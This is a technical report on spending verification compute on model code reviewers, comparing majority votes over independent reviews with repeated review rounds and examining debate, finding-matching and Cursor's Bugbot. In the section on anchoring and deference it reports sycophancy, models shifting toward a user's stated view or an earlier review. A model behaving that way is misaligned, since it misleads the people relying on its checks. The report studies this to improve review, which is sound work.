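# Parallel Independent Reviews and Sequential Repeated Reviews: Majority Voting as a Use of Verification Compute

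## What a model reviewer produces and how more compute can be spent on it

In automated review, a language model looks for errors in a finished piece of work, such as a change to a program, a technical document or a mathematical proof. It is most common in software, where programmers submit each change as a pull request, a bundle of edits that somebody checks before it joins the main code. Models now write more code than people can thoroughly check, so companies also use models to check it. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) reports that a model reviews every pull request at OpenAI, and that by October 2025 the same system was handling more than 100,000 a day from outside the company. Programmers changed their code in response to 52.7% of its comments.

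A model reviewer misses real errors and reports errors that do not exist, and a second run gives a different list. Extra compute could be used to run several independent reviews and vote on their results, or to review the same work again with the earlier results in view. In this report, the artifact is the work under review, and a reviewer is one run of a language model tasked with finding errors in it. Verification compute is the model calls, tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) and time used to check work rather than produce it.

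### One review, from prompt to score

In *Cross-Context Review*, Song (2026) prompted Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, to check each of 30 artifacts for factual accuracy, internal consistency, fitness for its environment, possible misreadings and missing content. For every issue, the model had to give a location, a description, a type, a severity and a suggested fix. Song had planted five errors in each artifact so that a program could score the answers. One of the errors was in a function that counts business days. The function below is an invented, shorter version with Song's error and one more.

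```python
def business_days(start: date, end: date, holidays=None) -> int:
    """Count business days from start to end, including both."""
    holidays = set(holidays or ())
    count, day = 0, start
    while day < end:
        if not (day.weekday() >= 6 or day in holidays):
            count += 1
        day += timedelta(days=1)
    return count
```

Python numbers the days of the week from 0 for Monday to 6 for Sunday, so the test `>= 6` skips only Sundays and counts Saturdays as business days. This is the error that Song planted. The other error is `day < end`, which stops the loop one day early, although the function is described as including the last day. For Monday to Friday, the function returns 4 instead of 5. For Monday to Saturday, the two errors cancel and it correctly returns 5, so testing that range would not reveal either one.

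Suppose a reviewer returns three findings, a finding being one specific error that a reviewer reports, whether or not it is real:

1. `weekday() >= 6` lets Saturdays through and should be `>= 5`.
2. `day in holidays` raises a TypeError when the caller passes no holidays.
3. Adding one day at a time can skip or repeat a day when the clocks change.

The Saturday finding is correct. The reported TypeError cannot occur, because the function's first line turns a missing list into an empty set. The reported clock problem cannot occur either, because `date` values have no time of day. The list also omits a real bug, the loop that ends a day early.

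The TypeError example is based on a real case. *SWR-Bench* (Zeng, Shi and colleagues, 2026) introduced a test set of 1,000 pull requests from open-source Python projects. In one of them, from the astronomy library astropy, a review tool warned of a TypeError that could not occur because the same change had already given the variable a safe type. The researchers read 100 false findings about how code behaves and attributed 48 of them to this kind of failure to account for the surrounding code.

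Scoring the example takes three counts: one true positive (a real error reported), two false positives (findings that match no real error) and one false negative (a real error missed). Precision is the share of findings that are real, here 1/3. Recall is the share of real errors found, here 1/2. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two:

F1 = 2 × (1/3 × 1/2) / (1/3 + 1/2) = 0.4

The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of its two inputs, so a reviewer that flags every line gains little from its perfect recall.

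Published scores look low by this measure. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model from 2025, reached a precision of 17%, a recall of 23% and an F1 of 19% in the best review tool that Zeng and colleagues compared. Half of their pull requests are clean, and any comment on a clean one counts as false. Scores also depend heavily on how the experimenter matches findings to known errors. Zeng and colleagues used a second model to decide whether a finding names a known error, while Song used a program that compares line numbers and wording. *More Rounds, More Noise* (Song, 2026), a second experiment on the same artifacts, improved the comparison of wording. The F1 of a single fresh review rose from 28.6% to 37.6%, which Song attributes to the matcher rather than to better reviewing. The treatment of duplicates also affects scores. If the reviewer above had reported the Saturday error twice, its precision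 would be 1/4 under the rule of Song's second experiment and still 1/3 under that of Zeng and colleagues. It therefore makes sense to trust differences within one experiment but not comparisons of F1 across papers.

F1 also weighs precision and recall equally, which few users would. Trębacz and colleagues want each comment to maximize a different quantity:

P(correct) × cost saved − cost of human checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

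The OpenAI group accepted somewhat lower recall to get fewer false alarms, because developers bypass a noisy tool. For automatic checks during model training, where no human has to read the output, they prefer higher recall even if it brings more false alarms. Instructions alone can shift this balance considerably, from reporting only certain and critical problems to reporting everything the reviewer can find.

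### Why a second run gives a different list

A language model writes one token at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software draws one according to those probabilities, which is called sampling. The model computes the next probabilities from the text so far, including the token just drawn, so a different draw early in a review can lead the model to examine a different part of the code.

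A setting called temperature controls how often the draw departs from the most likely token. At temperature 0 the software always takes the most likely token, so repeated runs should be identical. Commercial services still return varying output, and *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, from the AI company Thinking Machines, traces most of the variation to server load. A server processes many users' requests in one batch, and the size of the batch can change the order in which the chip adds numbers. The order matters because computers round. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes out as 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes out as 0.1. When two tokens are almost tied, a rounding difference can change which one is chosen. Researchers running review experiments usually don't want to remove the randomness anyway. Song's second experiment used temperature 1.0. Huang, Tang and colleagues (2026)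 used the same temperature in *Pessimistic Verification for Open-Ended Math Questions* because they wanted diverse responses.

The catch rate, r, is the probability that one review reports a given real error. The false repeat rate, f, is the probability that one review reports a given false finding. If r is 0.8 for the Saturday error and 0.3 for the early end of the loop, most runs will report the first and about 30% will report the second. The lists will therefore differ from run to run, as Zeng and colleagues found when they ran one model five times. Rerunning the model does not change r, so an error with a catch rate near zero stays hidden however often the same model reads the same code.

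Besides its training, a run can use only the text in its context window. Anthropic's *Context windows* defines this as all the text a model can reference when generating a response, including the response itself, and compares it to working memory. Earlier messages in a session and the model's own answers accumulate in the window. Claude Fable 5.2's window holds a million tokens, according to Anthropic's *How large is the context window on paid Claude plans?*, which equates 200,000 tokens with about 500 pages. However, accuracy falls as the window fills, and text that is irrelevant to the review also takes up space.

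A fresh session starts with only what the user or the software puts in the context window. An independent review is a review in a fresh session that contains neither the conversation that produced the artifact nor any other review. Independent reviews are not necessarily statistically independent, because two reviews by the same model can easily contain the same mistake.

### Findings and verdicts

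Many reviewers also give a verdict, a judgment on whether the artifact as a whole is acceptable. The output format in OpenAI's *Build Code Review with the Codex SDK* separates the verdict from the list of findings. Each finding has a title, an explanation, a file and line range, a confidence score and a priority. The verdict is a single field with two permitted values, "patch is correct" and "patch is incorrect".

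Majority voting works differently on verdicts and on findings. If one reviewer of the function above reports only the Saturday error, a second only the early end of the loop, and a third only the imaginary TypeError, all three reject the function. The vote on the verdict is then unanimous and correct, even though the third reviewer had no good reason to reject. A majority vote on the findings returns an empty list, because only one reviewer reported each. Every reviewer gives a verdict, but nobody asked the one who spotted the Saturday error whether the loop ends too early, and the vote counts that omission as a judgment that the loop is fine. Counting findings also requires matching them first, since two reviewers rarely describe an error in the same words.

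Judging a reviewer's verdicts takes two rates: the share of flawed work it rejects and the share of sound work it wrongly rejects. *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) had 29 models check steps of competition mathematics and found that the weaker ones marked nearly every step as correct. Such a model almost never rejects sound work, but it is useless as a reviewer because it rarely rejects flawed work either.

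Papers disagree on which class of work to call positive, and the standard terms change meaning accordingly. *Delulu* (2026), a test of whether models can spot invented code, takes the flawed item as the positive class, so its recall is the share of flawed items rejected. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) takes correct code as positive; there a false negative is good code that the model rejects, and a false positive is buggy code that it lets through. Pandit and colleagues and Huang and colleagues follow the second convention for mathematics. Suppose a reviewer judges 50 flawed and 50 sound programs, and rejects 30 of the flawed ones and 5 of the sound ones:

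| Measure | Flawed work is positive | Sound work is positive |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 60% | 90% |
| False positive rate | 10% | 40% |
| Precision | 86% | 69% |
| F1 | 71% | 78% |

Both columns describe the same 100 decisions. Pandit and colleagues also use Balanced F1, the harmonic mean of the share of sound work accepted and the share of flawed work rejected. Here it is 72%. They warn that ProcessBench, an older benchmark of mathematical solutions, reports the same measure simply as F1.

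### Two schedules, and three things called sequential

The parallel schedule works like this:

1. Open n fresh sessions and give each the artifact and a review prompt, and nothing else.
2. Collect the n lists and group the findings that describe the same error.
3. Keep a finding if at least k of the n reviewers report it.

The last step is a k-of-n rule, which keeps a finding if at least k of the n reviews report it. A majority vote sets k above half of n, and the union sets k to 1. The same rule can combine verdicts. For example, Huang and colleagues reject a proof as soon as one of several parallel checks finds a flaw, which sets k to 1 for rejections.

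The sequential schedule proceeds in review rounds, each of them one pass over the artifact:

1. Have a reviewer examine the artifact and list its findings.
2. Present the artifact again, usually with text from the earlier round, and ask for errors that the earlier round missed.
3. Add the new findings to the old ones and remove repeats.
4. Stop after a set number of rounds, or when a round adds nothing.

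Either schedule can end with validation, a separate check of whether one proposed finding is real and whether it matters. Parallel reviews can run at the same time, so five take about as long as one plus the time to merge them, while each round of a sequence has to wait for the one before. Reviews that run one after another still count as parallel if they are independent. In one condition of Song's second experiment, the second round gets only the artifact, in a fresh session, and the two lists are then pooled. This amounts to two independent reviews under the union rule, even though the second is labeled a round.

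The word "sequential" is more ambiguous than "parallel" because researchers apply it to three different uses of compute. Pandit and colleagues use it to mean longer reasoning within one review session, where the model writes more tokens of working before it gives a single answer. In their tests, this helped more than a vote over many short attempts.

In Song's rounds, by contrast, a reviewer goes over the unchanged artifact again. In *Cross-Context Review*, the second review happens in the same session, with the first review still in context. In *More Rounds, More Noise*, it happens in a new session. In some conditions, that session also receives the questions raised in the first round, with or without answers from another session playing the author.

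In some loops, somebody repairs the artifact between rounds. OpenAI's *Codex code review in GitHub* describes the ordinary version, in which the model posts a review, the user tells it to fix one of the findings, and it pushes the change to the pull request. Any later review covers a different text, from which some errors are gone and to which the repair may have added new ones. Song's first paper went through such a loop. A fresh session found 15 errors in the draft, and after the corrections another fresh session found 10 faults in the references, including seven entries with invented or wrong author names. One review was not enough for that paper, but the example can't show whether a further round beats a vote, because the text changed between rounds and there was no count of the remaining errors. The main comparison is therefore between a vote over independent reviews and further rounds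 on an unchanged artifact, where both schedules face the same set of errors.

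## What a reviewer inherits from earlier text, and what a fresh session removes

When a model checks work in the session that produced it, the context window already contains the instructions, the drafts, the reasons for each choice, and often a statement that the work is finished and correct. The model can then anchor on an earlier answer, defer to someone's stated view, review less well because the input is long, or leave its own errors uncorrected. A fresh session removes the text that causes these four problems, but it seems to improve actual reviews less than the first experiment on it suggested.

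### Anchoring, deference and long inputs

Anchoring occurs when early information influences later judgments disproportionately. Song cites experiments by Lou and Sun that found it in language models. It probably happens because models learn to write text that fits what came before. After a paragraph explaining why the loop in `business_days` is right, a review that agrees is a more natural continuation than one that checks the loop from scratch.

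*What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?* (Qian, 2026) measured a similar effect in small committees of models discussing 50 opinion questions. For two open models, Qian could read the probability of each possible answer. Once one of these models had stated its answer, the probability of that answer stayed near its maximum, and an objection from another model moved it on average by at most about 3 percentage points. Holding firm is not a mistake on opinion questions, which have no correct answer, but a reviewer that holds as firmly to its approval of a faulty loop gains little from a second look.

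Deference, which researchers usually call sycophancy, is a model's tendency to move toward someone else's view. That view can come from a user who writes "I've already checked the date logic" or from an earlier review left in the context window. Song cites Sharma and colleagues, who found that models trained on human ratings tend to agree rather than challenge, probably in part because raters like agreement. Whether a model defers to another's answer or anchors on its own, the second opinion contains less new information than it seems to.

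Input length itself also hurts performance. Song cites Liu and colleagues, who found that models use the beginning and end of a long input better than its middle, and Hong and colleagues, who saw performance decline with input length in 18 models. Song puts a typical production session at more than 50,000 tokens and a fresh review at about 5,000. Current context windows hold far more than either, but software can still set a lower limit. In *Beyond Symmetric Agents*, Ferreira, Liu and Zheng (2026) found that long transcripts had exceeded the context windows on their servers without warning. Fixing this moved the method with the long transcripts from 1.8 points behind its competitor to level with it.

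### Errors in the model's own turn

In 2024, Jie Huang and colleagues reported that language models could not correct their own reasoning without outside feedback, and that their attempts sometimes made the answers worse. The report did not establish whether the models lacked the necessary knowledge or failed to use it.

Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, separated the two by placing the same error in two different positions. In one version, the user's message asks for 1 + 1 and adds that the answer is 3. In the other, the wrong answer stands at the start of the model's own reply, and the model continues from there. If the model corrects the user's error and leaves its own, it had the knowledge. Tsui calls the relative loss the self-correction blind spot:

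blind spot = 1 − (accuracy with the error in the model's turn) / (accuracy with the error in the user's message)

On trivial questions like this one, Claude Sonnet 4 reached the right answer 99.7% of the time when the error was the user's and 42.7% of the time when the error was its own, a blind spot of 57%. The average blind spot was 64.5% across 14 open models without reasoning training and three test sets ranging up to multi-step mathematics.

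Tsui traces the gap to training examples. In most collections used to train ordinary chat models, the median example contains no word such as "Wait" or "However" that might introduce a correction. In two collections written by reasoning models, the median example contains 30 such words in one and 170 in the other. Appending "Wait" after the error cut the blind spot by 89.3%, and further training on 5,306 examples with corrections cut it by 76% in one small model. Tsui also shifted the internal activity of Llama 3.1 8B toward the pattern it shows when the error belongs to the user. The model's success rate on its own errors in school mathematics rose from 1.9% to 25.8%, while a random shift of the same size had no effect.

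The blind spot is small in reasoning models, which write out their work at length and correct it often before they answer. In a 70-billion-parameter Llama model trained on DeepSeek-R1's output, it was 11% on the trivial questions and slightly below zero on the two mathematical sets. The 2024 verdict therefore no longer holds for language models in general. However, the reasoning models Tsui tested were open ones from 2025. The test requires writing the start of the model's reply, which most commercial services do not allow, so the results provide little direct evidence about the strongest models of 2026.

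Tsui's setup also differs from a review. The models continue a reply, whereas a user who wants a review asks for one in a new message, and that request may itself prompt some checking. The 64.5% is therefore not an estimate of how many errors a same-session review misses.

### Song's experiment and its correction

*Cross-Context Review* comes closer to the practical question. Song ran reviews of the 30 artifacts, with their 150 planted errors, under four conditions, three times each, which makes 360 in all. The corrected results are:

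| Review | What the context holds | Findings per artifact | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh session | Artifact only | 4.5 | 31.5% | 27.1% | 28.6% |
| Same session, first review | Production history | 5.6 | 26.2% | 28.3% | 27.1% |
| Fresh session with the request | Original prompt and artifact | 4.3 | 27.4% | 21.8% | 23.8% |
| Same session, second review | Production history and first review | 5.5 | 21.0% | 22.7% | 21.7% |

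The fresh session beat the second same-session review (p = 0.004 after adjustment for three comparisons). It did not reliably beat the first same-session review (p = 0.26) or the fresh session that was also given the request (p = 0.057).

The paper's first version claimed all three victories and said the ranking held in every run. Song had tested only the first run, and later found from the records that the fresh session came first only in that run. Song also excluded one run of the first same-session review. In 92% of that run's findings, the description appeared word for word in the script that wrote the result files, so Song could not confirm that the text was unedited model output. The excluded run had scored 19.4%, against 25.7% and 28.6% for the other two. If it were included, the advantage over a single same-session review would still count as significant (p = 0.043). Song also withdrew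 the claimed advantages over that review by type of artifact, severity and type of error, along with two figures wrongly attributed to Tsui. Song still quotes the old comparison in *More Rounds, More Noise*.

Even the surviving result leans on the first run:

| F1 | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh session | 37.2% | 25.0% | 23.7% |
| Same session, second review | 18.7% | 22.5% | 23.9% |

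Without run 1, the averages are about 24% and 23%. Language also complicates the comparison, because the same-session reviewers wrote in Korean, like the artifacts, and the fresh ones wrote in English. English may have helped the model reason, but the scoring program compared findings with Korean descriptions and may have given the English findings too little credit.

There is moderate evidence for running a second review in a fresh session, but no good evidence that a single same-session review is worse than a fresh one. The second same-session pass mainly lost precision. In a later experiment, Song attributes such losses to pressure to report something new and to reviewers who start criticizing the earlier conversation instead of the artifact.

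A fresh session can also remove information the reviewer needs. If the user had said only in the conversation that `business_days` should include the last day, a reviewer who saw only the code would have no reason to object to `day < end`. Restoring the request didn't improve the reviews in Song's experiment, but planted errors are a poor test of this because they come from editing the artifact, not from misunderstanding the user. It seems sensible to give a fresh reviewer the requirements but not the discussion of how the author met them.

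### Reviewers that read each other

Fresh sessions can lose their independence if each one reads what the others wrote, and experiments on multi-agent debate show the effect. In the usual form of debate, several runs of a model answer a question separately, then read each other's answers and arguments and may revise their own. After a few rounds, a vote decides the final answer. Voting on the first answers is the same procedure without the reading and revision.

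*Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) compared debate with majority voting, using five agents on seven benchmarks. A single Qwen2.5 7B agent averaged 72%, compared with 74% for the best of nine debate arrangements and 77% for a majority vote without debate. For Llama 3.1 8B, the figures were 62%, 70% and 72%.

They explain this with a simple model of belief. An agent holds a number of counts for each possible answer, and its chance of giving an answer equals that answer's share of the counts. For every answer it reads, it adds one count. Suppose an agent has 3 counts for the right answer and 2 for a wrong one, so that it is right 60% of the time, and it reads five answers from agents like itself. On average three of the five are right, which makes 6 counts out of 10, still 60%. In a particular debate, four may be right and the belief rises to 70%, or two may be right and it falls to 50%.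 In symbols, with p for an agent's belief in the right answer and t for the round:

E[p in round t | round t − 1] = p in round t − 1

A process with this property is a martingale. The agents all read the same answers, so their beliefs rise or fall together. Their final answers become more alike, but each agent is no more likely to be right.

In the model, answers count as votes and arguments have no effect. If agents could recognize correct arguments, their belief in the right answer would tend to rise. Choi and colleagues imitated this by using the answer key to freeze every correct answer as soon as an agent gave it, and the Qwen average rose as high as 84%. The case for debate therefore depends on whether models can tell good arguments from bad ones without an answer key.

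Debating agents often follow the majority. Wu, Li and Li (2025) tested agents in *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?* on logic puzzles about characters who always tell the truth, always lie, or may do either. Agents that started in a correct majority ended up right more than 97% of the time. When facing a wrong majority, Gemini 2.5 Flash recovered in 34.4% of cases, GPT-5 mini in 30.0%, and the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, in one of the teams, in only 3.6%.

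Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *The Cost of Consensus*, found the same with teams of ten identical small models, which adopted the most common answer at rates of up to 85.5%. Conformity was high even when agents saw only two other answers. Control agents received the same request to revise but saw no one else's answer. They were at least as accurate as the debating agents, and debate used 2.1 to 3.4 times as many tokens. If five reviewers agree after reading each other's reviews, their agreement may count for little more than one opinion.

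*If Multi-Agent Debate is the Answer, What is the Question?* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2025) tested five debate methods with four models on nine benchmarks. No method significantly beat a single step-by-step answer in more than 20% of the 36 combinations of model and benchmark. Mixing models appeared to help. When agents used GPT-4o mini or Llama 3.1 70B at random, the four methods tested this way scored 2.7% to 8.2% higher than the average of their single-model versions. But the paper did not compare these mixed debates with a vote over the same mix of models.

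Ferreira and colleagues compared debate with voting in 80 teams, each made up of three different small models. A vote over nine independent answers from a team's models beat three rounds of debate by 1.04 points. With identical agents, debate tied with the vote on three tasks and lost on one, while using 3.4 times as many tokens. Mixed teams were better at correcting themselves, overturning 63.7% of wrong first-round majorities compared with 42.9% for identical agents, but voting on the same number of answers still worked at least as well as debate.

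Debate helps in some settings. In Wu's puzzles with four characters, a vote over the first answers of three different models solved 17%, while the team solved 69% after debate. With eight characters, the share rose from 3% to 36%. In these puzzles, an agent can check an argument against the rules, which is the condition that Choi's model leaves out. However, the comparison overstates the benefit of debate, because the agents worked through the puzzle one character at a time, which used far more compute than the first vote, and a stronger model could break ties.

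Other gains are smaller or need extra components. In the study by Choi and colleagues, the best debate with assigned roles such as doctor and psychologist reached 84.2% on medical questions, against 82.4% for a vote. *Remember and Reweight* (2026) adds a memory and confidence weights to debate, and on average it beat a nine-answer vote that used the same number of model calls. In *Statistical Scouting Finds Debate-Safe but Not Debate-Useful Cases* (2026), debate did only slightly better than voting, with many wins and losses that canceled out. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) cites an experiment in which several multi-agent designs matched a single call only when the input was heavily corrupted.

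Most of these experiments use questions with one correct answer, so applying their results to lists of findings requires some inference. They suggest letting reviewers search without seeing each other's work and share findings only afterward, when another session can test a specific claim against the code. Ferreira and colleagues also found that nearly all the benefit of debate came with the first exchange. Accuracy in their mixed teams rose from 84.6% to 87.2% and then stayed flat through five rounds.

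### What every fresh session still shares

A new session still runs on the same weights, trained on the same data. Tsui's results on natural errors indicate how much this matters. Tsui collected mistakes that three small models had made and left uncorrected, then presented them to the same models in the user's message instead of the model's own turn. The models corrected only 4.3% to 10.8% of them, depending on the model and the test set, and may have lacked the knowledge to fix the rest. Larger models would presumably do better, but Song's fresh sessions with Opus 4.6 still missed 73% of the planted errors.

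A fresh session doesn't fully hide who wrote the artifact, either. Song cites Panickssery and colleagues, who found that models rate their own output above comparable text from other sources. A fresh session no longer labels the text as the model's own, but the style is unchanged. The artifact also contains its author's claims, and a comment saying that a line skips weekends can anchor a fresh reviewer just as a remark in the conversation would.

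Every session also starts from the same prompt. Qian told the same models either to seek common ground or to stress-test each other's positions. Depending on the committee, 70.7% to 96.3% of replies reported strong agreement under the first instruction and 9.5% to 19.3% under the second. Yet in at least 92% of comparisons, the models ended the debate with the same answer they had at the start. A stern review prompt may likewise produce more objections without improving the reviewer's judgment. And if the prompt includes an experienced engineer's approval of the change, every fresh reviewer sees that opinion from the start.

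## How a majority-vote ensemble of reviewers is built

In a majority-vote ensemble, a program runs the reviews in parallel and combines their lists of findings into one. Grouping the findings is the hardest step, because reviewers often attribute the same error to different lines.

### Making the reviews differ

Random sampling alone makes a model's findings vary a good deal between runs. In *PROBE*, Paina, Müller and colleagues (2026) ran GPT-5.6 Luna, one of OpenAI's cheaper models, ten times on the same 20 open-source projects. On average, only 57% of the findings from one run also appeared in another.

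Changing the order of the input can add more variety between runs. Cursor, which makes a code editor, did this for Bugbot, its pull request reviewer. Each run received the diff (the listing of changed lines) in a different random order, which "nudged the model toward different lines of reasoning", according to Kaplan in *Building a better Bugbot*. One likely reason is that shuffling changes which code falls in the neglected middle of a long input. Kaplan doesn't compare this with runs that all used the same order, so the size of the benefit is unknown.

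Some companies vary the instructions instead. Cloudflare, which runs internet infrastructure, launches up to seven specialized reviewers covering areas such as security, performance and documentation. Together they search for more kinds of problems, but their findings overlap too little for a vote to be useful. If only the security reviewer looks for leaked passwords, no other reviewer will report one, and a rule that requires two reports would delete the finding. Specialized reviewers are therefore better suited to a union of their findings, or a separate vote within each specialty.

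A fourth option is to use different models. *The Star Chamber*, a post on the Mozilla.ai blog, describes a tool of the same name that sends one request to Claude, GPT and Gemini in parallel. Because all three get the same task, it makes sense for a program to count how many of them report each finding.

Splitting a large artifact among many sessions serves a different purpose from majority voting. When Paina and colleagues had Luna audit each project in a single session, it found 0.9% of the bugs that maintainers later fixed. It found 7.6% when they divided the files into small groups, gave each group its own session and added background on the project. Each file still had only one assigned reviewer, so there were no votes to count. For a large codebase, it makes sense to split first and then repeat the review of each part.

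### Deciding which findings are the same

A vote counts matching findings, so the matching rule can change the result as much as the threshold does. Suppose three reviewers of the `business_days` function each report one problem:

| Reviewer | Line | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | `weekday() >= 6` lets Saturdays through |
| B | 1 | A range from Friday to Sunday returns 2 instead of 1 |
| C | 6 | `day in holidays` raises a TypeError when the caller passes no holidays |

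A and B have found the same error. A describes the cause, while B describes the symptom and points to the top of the function. C's TypeError is imaginary. If the ensemble keeps findings with at least two votes, four plausible matching rules give four different results:

| Two findings match if they have | Groups | What the ensemble keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Lines at most five apart | A + B + C | One "unanimous" finding that mixes a real error with an imaginary one |
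| The same line | A + C, B | One finding with two votes, again a mixture |
| The same line and similar wording | A, B, C | Nothing |
| One fix that resolves both | A + B, C | The Saturday error |

Loose matching wrongly counts A and C as agreeing, and strict matching misses the agreement between A and B. The Star Chamber tool groups findings that share a location and one of four broad categories. Its developer considers this more reliable than fuzzy text matching. Here the tool would probably combine A with C, since both concern correctness and point to line 6.

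The same problem affects published figures on how repeatable reviews are. In *Snyk VulnBench JS 1.0*, Tal, Kloos and colleagues (2026) ran five Claude configurations five times each on ten small JavaScript applications and compared the results with those of Snyk Code, their company's conventional security scanner. With each configuration counted separately, the models reproduced 158 of the scanner's findings, 134 of them in all five runs. The models also reported 161 findings that the scanner had not, 80 of them in only one run.

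Confirmed errors seem to recur across runs, while the others mostly don't. This difference may well be real, but the two matching rules exaggerate it. A model received credit for a scanner finding if it named the right type of vulnerability anywhere in the application, whereas an extra finding counted as repeated only if the type, file and line were all the same. If a model reported the same extra flaw at line 40 in one run and line 42 in the next, the program recorded two flaws, each seen once.

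**Lines and keywords.** In *More Rounds, More Noise*, Song used a program that scores each pair of findings on whether their lines are within five of each other, how many keywords overlap, and whether similar phrases occur. A score above 2.0 counts as a match. Such a program takes little compute and always returns the same answer, but ordinary grammar can cause it to miss matches. Korean attaches particles to the ends of words, so the same noun can look like two different keywords, and Song had to add a step that strips them. The ranking of Song's conditions stayed the same for every cutoff tested between 1.0 and 3.0, which suggests that a crude matcher can be good enough for comparing methods. Matching errors matter more in a vote, because it decides about individual findings, and some pairs, such as A and B above, share no useful keyword.

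BLEU, an older measure of text similarity from machine translation, counts the word sequences that two texts share. Zeng and colleagues asked people to pick the better review in each of 1,000 pairs, then used BLEU to select the one closer to the original human discussion. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 100 is perfect agreement. BLEU scored between −35 and −41, meaning the review it selected tended to be the one people had rejected. A model that checked which known errors each review had found scored 53 to 62, about the same as the agreement between two people.

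BLEU failed partly because it favored short, chatty comments that resembled the human discussion over structured reports that named the error. Reviews from one model share a style, so BLEU would probably do better at grouping their findings. But it could still group opposite claims that share nearly every word, such as "the loop ends one day early" and "the loop ends one day late".

Paina and colleagues use text similarity only to discard pairs of findings that are very unlikely to match. Their program computes six measures for each pair, based on line overlap, shared code and function names, and embeddings, which are lists of numbers that lie close together for texts with similar meanings. It keeps a pair if any one of these measures is high enough. Gemini 3.5 Flash, a Google model, then reads both findings with their code and decides whether fixing the cause of one would also resolve the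 other.

They tested this on 307 findings in which experts had confirmed 67 matching pairs. The first stage discarded 97.3% of the 17,177 possible pairs without losing a true match. The model then recognized 65 or 66 of the 67 in each of five runs and added at most one wrong pair per run.

Other tests also support using models to match findings. In *LLM-based Code Auditing by Inferring and Evaluating Developer Assumptions* (2026), a model had to decide whether findings matched known vulnerabilities, and it agreed with two security researchers on 48 of 50. In the other two cases, the model rejected a true match. Zeng and colleagues report kappas of 71 to 87 for a similar task, across pairs of people and models. Having a model vote three times on each match barely improved on a single call. Both tests compare findings with an answer key, but a majority vote requires comparing findings with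 each other, as Paina's test does.

A model that occasionally fails to match two reports of the same error does the most damage when the number of reports is close to the voting threshold. If two of eight reviewers report an error and the rule requires two, one missed match removes the error from the combined review. If five report it, their reports form ten pairs, so the error will usually still meet the threshold after one or two missed matches.

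The program also has to combine matched pairs into groups, and a vague finding can join groups that should stay apart. For example, the finding "The loop counts the wrong days" could match both the Saturday error and the early end of the loop. A program that joins everything connected by a match would then merge two real errors into one comment. It could instead require a new finding to match every member of a group, although this will separate some findings that belong together.

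Matching can even cost more than reviewing. With n reviews of m findings each, the number of pairs from different reviews is:

pairs = m² × n(n − 1) / 2

Three reviews with three findings each give 27 pairs of findings from different reviews, while eight such reviews give 252. Paina and colleagues spent $1,007 to reduce 27,737 findings from the ten Luna runs to 7,472 distinct ones. The runs had cost about $15 each. The expense is trivial for a single pull request with a dozen findings, but it belongs in the budget for an audit of a whole project.

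Leaving duplicates in place has a drawback too. When Song pooled two independent reviews, 30% of the findings repeated a real error already on the list, compared with 15% in a single review.

### Counting, merging and filtering

Once the groups exist, the program should count reviewers rather than reports, so that a reviewer who mentions the Saturday error twice gets one vote. It then applies the threshold, which works to the extent that real errors recur more often than false ones. Raising k removes real errors along with false alarms. In Paina's experiment, a single run of Muse Spark 1.3, a Meta model, found 15.9% of the bugs that maintainers later fixed, and the union of five runs found 26.7%. Under the strictest threshold, which kept only findings that appeared in all ten Luna runs, 10.5% of findings matched one of those bugs, compared with 7.0% for a single run.

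Those precision figures are low mainly because the answer key contains only bugs that maintainers fixed within 18 months. A panel of models judged 85% of the findings to be real bugs, and a human grader checked a sample of the panel's judgments. The experiment therefore measures how well a threshold selects bugs that maintainers would fix. The gain in the share of findings that are real bugs could be larger or smaller.

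An ensemble can also use vote thresholds to sort findings without deleting any. The Star Chamber tool starts its list with issues that all models raised, followed by those that at least two raised, and then those that only one raised, which the developer may treat as an insight or as noise. This suits a person who will read the whole list, but a system that posts comments automatically still needs a cutoff.

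In the published example, the Star Chamber tool reviewed its own code and listed three issues that all the models agreed on. The developer reports that all three were real. But that run used a debate mode, in which each model reads an anonymous summary of the others' comments between rounds, so the reviews were not independent.

After the count, a model usually rewrites each group as one comment. If the Saturday error and the TypeError were wrongly matched, the model may also blend them into a single plausible paragraph. Keeping the original findings attached to the comment makes such a blend easier to spot. The last filters remove comment types the team doesn't want, repeats of earlier comments, and findings that fail validation.

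### Bugbot, from eight passes to an agent

The version of Bugbot that Cursor launched in July 2025 used nearly every step described so far:

1. Run eight passes in parallel, each with the diff in a different random order.
2. Put similar findings into one group.
3. Drop findings that only one pass reported.
4. Merge each group into a single description.
5. Remove unwanted categories, such as compiler warnings and documentation errors.
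6. Have a validator model look for false positives.
7. Remove findings that an earlier run had already posted.

The third step, which Kaplan calls majority voting, requires only two of the eight passes to report a finding, whereas a majority would be five. The difference matters most for errors that reviewers often miss. One example is the loop in `business_days` that ends too early, an error with an assumed catch rate of 0.3. If the eight passes were independent, at least two would report it 74% of the time, and at least five only 6% of the time. The lower threshold also admits more false findings, so the validator has more work.

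Zeng and colleagues use the term just as loosely. To build their test set, they had a model extract the known issues from each pull request three times, and they kept the pull request only if all three results were consistent. They describe this filter as majority voting, but it is a 3-of-3 rule. Anyone comparing "majority voting" across systems has to check which k each one used.

Cursor adopted the vote before it had a way to measure quality. Its engineers tried different configurations and kept those that seemed to produce fewer false positives. Kaplan calls parallel passes with voting one of the most effective early improvements, but that assessment is based on the engineers' impressions.

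Cursor later introduced the resolution rate, the share of reported bugs that a model judges the programmer to have fixed by the time the change is merged. Between the launch and version 11 in January 2026, the rate rose from 52% to over 70%, while the average number of bugs reported per run rose from 0.4 to 0.7. The first version already included the vote, so the vote can't account for these gains. Cursor has not published results for the same system with and without voting.

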